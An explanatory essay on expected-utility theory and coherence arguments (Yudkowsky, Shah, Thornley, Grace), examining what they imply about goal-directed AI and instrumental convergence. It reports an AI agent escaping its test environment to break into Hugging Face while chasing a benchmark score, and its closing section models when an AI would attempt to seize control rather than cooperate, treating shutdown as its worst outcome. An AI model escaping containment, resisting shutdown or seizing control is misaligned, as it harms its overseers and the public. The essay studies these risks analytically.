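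The choice of scale matters because economists often measure utility with gambles and then use it to work out how impatient people are. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $121 in a year. If utility is linear in money, this person discounts the future at 21% a year. If utility is the square root of money, the two payments have utilities of 10 and 11, and the discount rate is 10%. If the person's gambles fit the square root but their utility over time is nearly linear, an economist who uses the square root will conclude that they are about half as impatient as they are.

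## What follows for the claim that a coherent agent must maximise a particular utility function?

In debates about advanced AI, people often say that a coherent agent must maximise a utility function. This could mean that some utility function fits the agent's choices (existence), that the agent has a single utility scale, up to unit and zero point (uniqueness), or that coherence itself favours some outcomes over others (content). The VNM axioms support these claims to different degrees:

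| Claim | If the agent ranks gambles | If every option is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | True | True for any weak order over finitely many or countably many outcomes |
| Uniqueness | True, if a gamble's value must be the average of its prizes' values | False if there are three or more ranked outcomes, unless we add another format, such as a sum |
| Content | False | False |

The content claim fails even with gambles. If an agent satisfies the four axioms, an agent with exactly the reverse preferences also satisfies them, with the VNM utility −v in place of v. So an agent that tries to save as few lives as possible could be just as coherent as one that tries to save as many as possible.

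### From pizza to prices

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends utility functions without starting from axioms. He argues that an agent whose choices fit no utility function follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have done strictly better.

Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person has a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. They then accept a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom, which leaves them with the original slice and a penny less. No step involves chance. Yudkowsky notes that at least six orderings of the toppings would avoid the loss (there are 13 if we allow ties), and that the argument gives no reason to pick one over another.

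The swaps work only on someone who doesn't look ahead. As *a confusion about preference orderings* points out, an agent that plans even slightly may move to an option it likes less to reach one it likes more. A preference between two options therefore doesn't determine which swaps the agent will make. A customer who foresees that the three swaps lead back to mushroom pizza, minus a penny, can refuse the first one without giving up any of the circular preferences.

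Another sequence, which philosophers call an upfront money pump, catches some customers who do look ahead. The customer knows that the pizzeria will make these offers in order:

1. Take onion for a penny, or wait.
2. Take pineapple for free, or wait.
3. Take mushroom or onion for free.

The customer works backward. At the last step they would choose mushroom over onion, so at the second step they would be choosing between pineapple and mushroom, and would take pineapple. At the first step they are choosing between onion for a penny and pineapple, and they pay the penny. But they could have had onion for free by waiting twice. To be sure of avoiding this loss, a customer must be able to directly compare the two ways of getting onion, choose the free one and stick to that plan.

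Yudkowsky then moves from rankings to quantities with the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has a budget of $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, we can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life, such as $500,000, because he takes every option that costs less per life and rejects every option that costs more. If no price fits his choices, he could save more lives by moving money from an expensive option to a cheaper one.

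This is only approximately true, because some options may be too large for what remains of the budget. With $4 million left, Robert might save eight lives for $4 million because he can't afford to save 15 for $5 million. The price also may not be unique. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are none in between, then any price between those two figures fits his choices equally well. Nor does the price measure how much Robert cares about lives compared with money, since he doesn't care about money at all. With a larger budget, he would go further down the same list, and his price would rise even though his goal had not changed.

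The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants several things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. No fixed rate of exchange fits her trades, because the first trade implies that an orange is worth at least 4 apples and the second that it is worth at most 2. Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent never wastes anything it wants in this way, we can value everything it wants in a common unit, for example with an apple worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5.

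These values are closer to prices than to a full utility function. Suppose Ben ranks baskets by the number of apples times the number of oranges, and receives three offers that he does not foresee:

| Ben's trade | Apples | Oranges | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Gives 4 apples for 1 orange | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Gives 1 apple for 2 oranges | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 6 | 3 | 18 |

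No fixed rate fits these trades either, because an orange would have to be worth at least 4 apples in the first and at most 2 in the last. In hindsight, Ben should have made only the second trade, which would have left him with 8 apples and 3 oranges. Yudkowsky's rule correctly shows that a better combination of trades was available. But Ben had a utility function throughout, and every trade raised his utility. He missed the better combination because he didn't know what offers were coming, not because his preferences were inconsistent.

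If Ben had known about all the offers, he would have chosen the best basket he could reach. If he could also have made any fraction of each trade, some set of fixed prices would have fitted his choice. With different offers, he might have chosen a basket that fitted other prices. Even if an agent values every apple and orange at a fixed rate, its trades under certainty don't give its utility function a unique scale, because squaring the total value of every basket would not change those trades.

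### Where probability comes in

Yudkowsky says that probability plays no part up to this point. He introduces it with an offer to trade an apple for an orange if a coin lands heads and three plums if it lands tails. With the values above, the orange is worth 2 and the plums 1.5, so either is better than keeping the apple. The agent should accept the trade regardless of the probability of heads, and needs to know only that it prefers both prizes to the apple.

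Yudkowsky's next examples concern the weights an agent gives to uncertain results. If an agent gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7, it would give up an apple for a gamble that yields 0.8 apples either way, because it values the gamble at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. Weights that add up to more than 1 can therefore lead to a sure loss, and he gives a similar example for weights that add up to less than 1. These arguments constrain the agent's probabilities but do not determine where the utility of coffee lies between those of tea and milk.

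Utility differences matter in Yudkowsky's version of Allais's survey. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options gives the person a 50% chance of facing the first choice and otherwise nothing. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects the option and starts at the $1 million. Before a coin toss decides whether the person gets to play, they pay a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If they get to play, they pay another penny to switch back to the sure $1 million, so they have spent two pennies and the switch is where it started.

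Yudkowsky advises people facing these choices to ask whether an extra $4 million would improve their life by at least one ninth as much as the first $1 million. If receiving nothing has utility 0 and $1 million has utility 1, a 90% chance of $5 million is better than a sure $1 million when 0.9u > 1, where u is the utility of $5 million. So u must exceed 1 by more than one ninth. Comparing the sizes of these gains requires a utility scale. The advice also treats VNM utility as a measure of how much an outcome improves someone's life, an interpretation that Sen, Weymark and others dispute.

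Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that coherence theorems should exist, not as proofs. He uses sure trades to argue that a coherent agent has a utility function, and gambles to give that function a scale. He says that the real argument for expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which concerns decisions under uncertainty. He also says explicitly that coherence doesn't determine what an agent should value.

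### Shah's predictable universe

Many people concerned about AI drew the stronger conclusion from arguments like Yudkowsky's that an AI much smarter than humans would look to them like an expected-utility maximiser, because they would be unlikely to notice its inconsistencies. Such maximisers seemed dangerous, but the AI researcher Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the danger comes from systems that pursue goals, and that a system can maximise some utility function without pursuing goals.

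One of Shah's arguments imagines a deterministic universe in which an AI can predict exactly what will happen. If the VNM theorem alone showed that advanced AI was dangerous, it should show this about such an AI too, since perfect foresight would hardly make an AI safer. But an AI with perfect foresight doesn't need probabilities, so most of the axioms become irrelevant. Shah says only transitivity remains: if the AI chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. Nobody could infer a threat to humanity from that alone, so the VNM theorem alone can't show that advanced AI is dangerous.

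Shah suggests treating the VNM theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. A full record of an agent's strict pairwise choices among 100 outcomes contains 4,950 answers. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the 100 outcomes contains the same information. The reduction is much greater with lotteries, because even three outcomes have infinitely many, and the theorem lets us describe the agent's choices among all of them with one number for each outcome. But those numbers can be anything, so the theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes an agent can favour.

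Shah's argument needs two small qualifications. The axioms also require completeness, which is itself controversial. An AI in a deterministic universe may still be uncertain if it can't work out the consequences of what it knows, so Shah's premise that the AI predicts everything is essential.

A critic could also object that an AI might be dangerous because of how it handles risk, so an argument for danger could work in our universe but fail in the predictable one. We can answer this without assuming a predictable universe. An AI could care only about switching itself off with its next action, and rank gambles by the probability that it does so. It would satisfy all four axioms, including those about gambles, and would switch itself off at the first opportunity. Since the axioms allow this AI, they can't imply that every coherent AI is dangerous.

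Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. None of them has a goal in the ordinary sense, but each maximises some utility function over histories. The twitching robot's utility function fits what it does but doesn't explain it. A robot whose motors are driven by random numbers could behave identically to one that is trying to twitch as much as possible, until the battery runs low. Then the robot that is trying to twitch might look for another source of power, while the other would do nothing about the battery.

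Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), but thinks it misses an important connection between VNM coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. Shah expects an agent that contains an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that fits inside the agent must be fairly simple. A policy that assigns an arbitrary action to every history soon becomes too large to store. If the agent makes 300 choices between two actions, the policy needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

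Real agents must therefore have policies with shorter descriptions, but a short description need not include a goal. For example, "always take the action whose name starts with A" is very short and mentions no goal. So simplicity can make goals more likely only when we combine it with another fact about the agent, such as its success at difficult tasks in many environments.

### Do coherent agents need goals?

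One reply to Shah is that coherence arguments assume an agent wants something and explain how it must behave to avoid wasting its opportunities. They were never meant to prove that AI systems have goals. Yudkowsky's essay supports this reading, because he says at the start that Robert wants to save lives and Alice wants more fruit. Shah notes that Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* also starts with systems that have goals. On this reading, there is little disagreement about the mathematics, but the argument that AI systems are dangerous needs a separate reason to expect them to have goals.

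Yudkowsky offered one such reason in a reply to Shah in 2026. He argued that reinforcement learning penalises behaviour that goes in circles, because it usually rewards results. Suppose a training run awards 10 points for completing a task and deducts 1 for each unnecessary trade. An agent that makes three circular trades before completing the task scores 7, while one that makes no unnecessary trades scores 10. Training would remove the circular behaviour even though we could describe the first agent as strongly preferring histories that contain circles.

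Yudkowsky pointed to the breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, as a practical example of this. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how an agent powered by OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into the site while pursuing a high score on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agent took a long series of steps towards a result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trained systems might care mainly about arbitrary details of their own histories.

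This reply gives a good reason to expect results-focused training to produce results-focused agents, but it depends on what developers choose to grade. If they also grade how an agent behaves along the way, such as whether it asks permission, training may produce an agent that cares about that behaviour for its own sake. Which outcomes the agent favours would then depend on the grading rather than the axioms.

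Training on deterministic tasks doesn't give the agent a unique scale either, since the direct route would still be best if we squared every score.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) agrees that coherence permits any behaviour, but argues that coherence arguments may still discourage some of it. An agent whose inconsistency makes it lose something it cares about has a reason to change. The pizza eater who keeps losing pennies could benefit from settling on one ranking of toppings. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from the research group AI Impacts, similarly concludes that coherence does not logically require goals, but that agents with even weak goals face some pressure to become more coherent.

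This pressure has limits. Losing pennies matters to an agent only if it already cares about them, and it's hard to say whether the twitching robot cares about anything. If we infer what an agent cares about only from its behaviour, we face Shah's problem again. An agent that would need to spend a dollar's worth of computation to find a consistent ranking shouldn't do it to save three cents. The pizza eater can escape the cycle by adopting any of the six strict orderings, so the pressure doesn't determine which one they end up with. In a predictable environment, the pressure also stops once they have a ranking.

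Shah's defenders therefore divide the argument that advanced AI is dangerous into two claims. The first is that advanced AI systems will choose actions mainly for their effects on the world. The second is that a very capable system of this kind will tend to acquire resources and resist interference. The VNM axioms don't support the first claim, though training, competition between developers and the usefulness of goal-directed systems might.

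One defender illustrates the point with a stock-market game for high-school students who don't care how much pretend money they finish with. They would rather make the prices reach funny numbers, such as 666. The game would be full of easy profits that nobody took. A critic replies that these students would soon run out of money, and players who traded consistently would then set the prices.

The critic is right about markets where money determines who can keep trading. But the students who go broke haven't failed by their own standards if they got to see their favourite numbers. Competition can remove agents that don't seek resources, but this is a fact about the environment, which the axioms don't describe.

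### What caring about results adds

If we assume that an agent cares only about the final result, coherence has testable consequences again, even without gambles. Suppose a delivery robot can start in the hall or the garden. From either place it can reach the tea room or the coffee room by the end of the day, and all the routes are equally easy. If it always goes to the tea room from the hall and to the coffee room from the garden, no strict ranking of the two final positions fits its policy. A utility function over whole histories would fit, because journeys from the hall and from the garden are different histories.

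The test works because the robot can reach the same final result from more than one starting point. In general, we can list the final results the robot could reach from each point and the one its policy leads to, then check whether these choices form a cycle. If they don't, some strict ranking of the results fits the whole policy. As with pairwise choices, we have to rule out indifference first.

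But even a policy that passes has no unique utility scale. To plan for a final result in a deterministic environment, the robot can work backward and give each position s the value

V(s) = the largest V(s′) among the positions s′ that it can move to next.

If we replace every final utility V with f(V), where f is strictly increasing, the best moves stay the same. The largest of several transformed numbers is the transform of the largest, so every position's value changes from V(s) to f(V(s)). If moves have random results, the robot must average the values of the next positions, and the best move can change. Planning over many steps therefore requires a scale only when there is randomness along the way.

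### Incomplete preferences

All these replies assume completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, argues that no theorem shows that an agent will be liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as an expected-utility maximiser, although the AI safety literature often cites theorems as if they showed this. The VNM theorem, for instance, doesn't imply that an agent that violates the axioms will lose anything. That requires separate arguments, such as the pizza example, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails.

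Suppose an agent prefers tea with a biscuit to plain tea, but has no preference between coffee and either of them. The agent isn't indifferent between tea and coffee, because if it found them exactly equal, it would prefer tea with a biscuit to coffee. The argument for completeness is that this agent, having no preference against either swap, might trade tea with a biscuit for coffee and then the coffee for plain tea, losing the biscuit for nothing.

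Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up tea with a biscuit for coffee, it refuses plain tea. It never needs to decide whether it prefers tea or coffee. Every option in this example is certain, so the dispute doesn't depend on risk.

The main response is that the agent then behaves as if it had completed its preferences. After the first swap, it treats coffee as better than plain tea, and its later choices alone might seem to follow an ordinary ranking. But the same agent may swap coffee for plain tea if it started the day with coffee. No single ranking of the drinks fits both sequences. The first sequence requires coffee to be at least as good as tea with a biscuit, and so better than plain tea, while the second requires plain tea to be at least as good as coffee. Describing both requires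 a ranking of histories, and such rankings can fit any behaviour.

A stronger version of the response is that incomplete preferences cause agents to miss opportunities. Suppose an agent cares about taste and cost but has no rate of exchange between them, so it makes a swap only if neither gets worse. On Monday it could get a much tastier drink that costs slightly more. On Tuesday it could save a lot of money on a drink that tastes slightly worse. If it considers each offer alone, it refuses both, even though accepting both would improve the taste and reduce the cost over the two days. The agent therefore has a reason to commit to accepting such offers, which amounts to adopting a rate of exchange.

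This is a good argument against considering each choice in isolation, but it doesn't show that the agent needs complete preferences. If the agent knows about both offers, it can compare whole plans and see that accepting both is better in every respect than refusing both. It still doesn't have to decide how much money a given improvement in taste is worth. If it knows only the probability of each offer, committing to a plan is a gamble, and the agent needs preferences over lotteries to evaluate it.

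In a fully predictable environment with finitely many possible outcomes, the agent needs only to choose an outcome that it doesn't consider worse than any other it could reach. Such an outcome always exists if the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles. We can then construct a complete ranking that agrees with all those preferences and puts the chosen outcome above the others the agent could reach. The choice therefore maximises some utility function, although the ranking it represents includes comparisons that the agent never made.

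### Which arguments about AI need a scale?

Many arguments about dangerous AI need only a ranking of outcomes. For example, people often worry that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. In a predictable environment, whether it does depends on which available outcome the AI ranks first, not by how much. Shah adds that the kind of mistake also matters. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe, the result isn't a catastrophe. The worry is more serious if the function is wrong about something general, such as whether people care that their experiences are real.

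Another argument is that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources or continued operation, because these are useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The basic argument can be made using only a ranking of outcomes, without meaningful utility differences. If switching a robot off leads to one outcome, and leaving it on lets it reach any of nine others, then 90% of the strict rankings of the ten outcomes place one of those nine first.

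This calculation depends heavily on what counts as an outcome. Suppose a robot makes ten choices, each between two actions. It first chooses whether to enter a workshop or an empty room, and nine choices remain in either place. In the workshop, each of the 512 possible sequences of those nine choices produces a different object. In the empty room, all 512 sequences leave the world in the same final state.

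| What the robot ranks | Outcomes through the workshop | Outcomes through the empty room | Strict rankings that favour the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 512 | 1 | 512 in 513 |
| Whole histories of actions | 512 | 512 | Half |

The workshop is useful for nearly every goal about the final state, but if the robot cares about arbitrary details of its own actions, it has no more reason to enter the workshop than the empty room. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that an AI cares about results. It doesn't require a utility scale, because both cases use only rankings.

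The fractions are calculated as if every ranking were equally likely. Training doesn't pick rankings at random, so the fractions don't estimate how often real AI systems would seek resources. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that the meaning of instrumental convergence has been too unclear to support real predictions, and that on the best available interpretation it does poorly as a general model of how AI systems behave. The workshop example gives a precise version of the idea for one environment, but doesn't show that this version describes the systems developers build.

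A scale matters when an AI has to decide whether to take a risk. Suppose it can either cooperate with its developers and get a fairly good outcome for certain, or try to seize control. The attempt has a 30% chance of leading to its favourite outcome. If it fails, the developers shut the AI down, which it ranks last. If the favourite outcome has utility 1 and shutdown has utility 0, an expected-utility maximiser cooperates when the utility of cooperating is above 0.3 and tries to seize control when it is below. Two AIs that rank the three outcomes the same way could therefore act differently.

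This matters for proposals to make cooperation more attractive to AI systems. If an AI is certain that an attempt to seize control would succeed, a better offer helps only if it makes the AI rank cooperation first. If the attempt might fail, an offer that the AI ranks second, behind a successful takeover, could be enough. Developers would need to know the AI's preferences over gambles to work out how good the offer must be.
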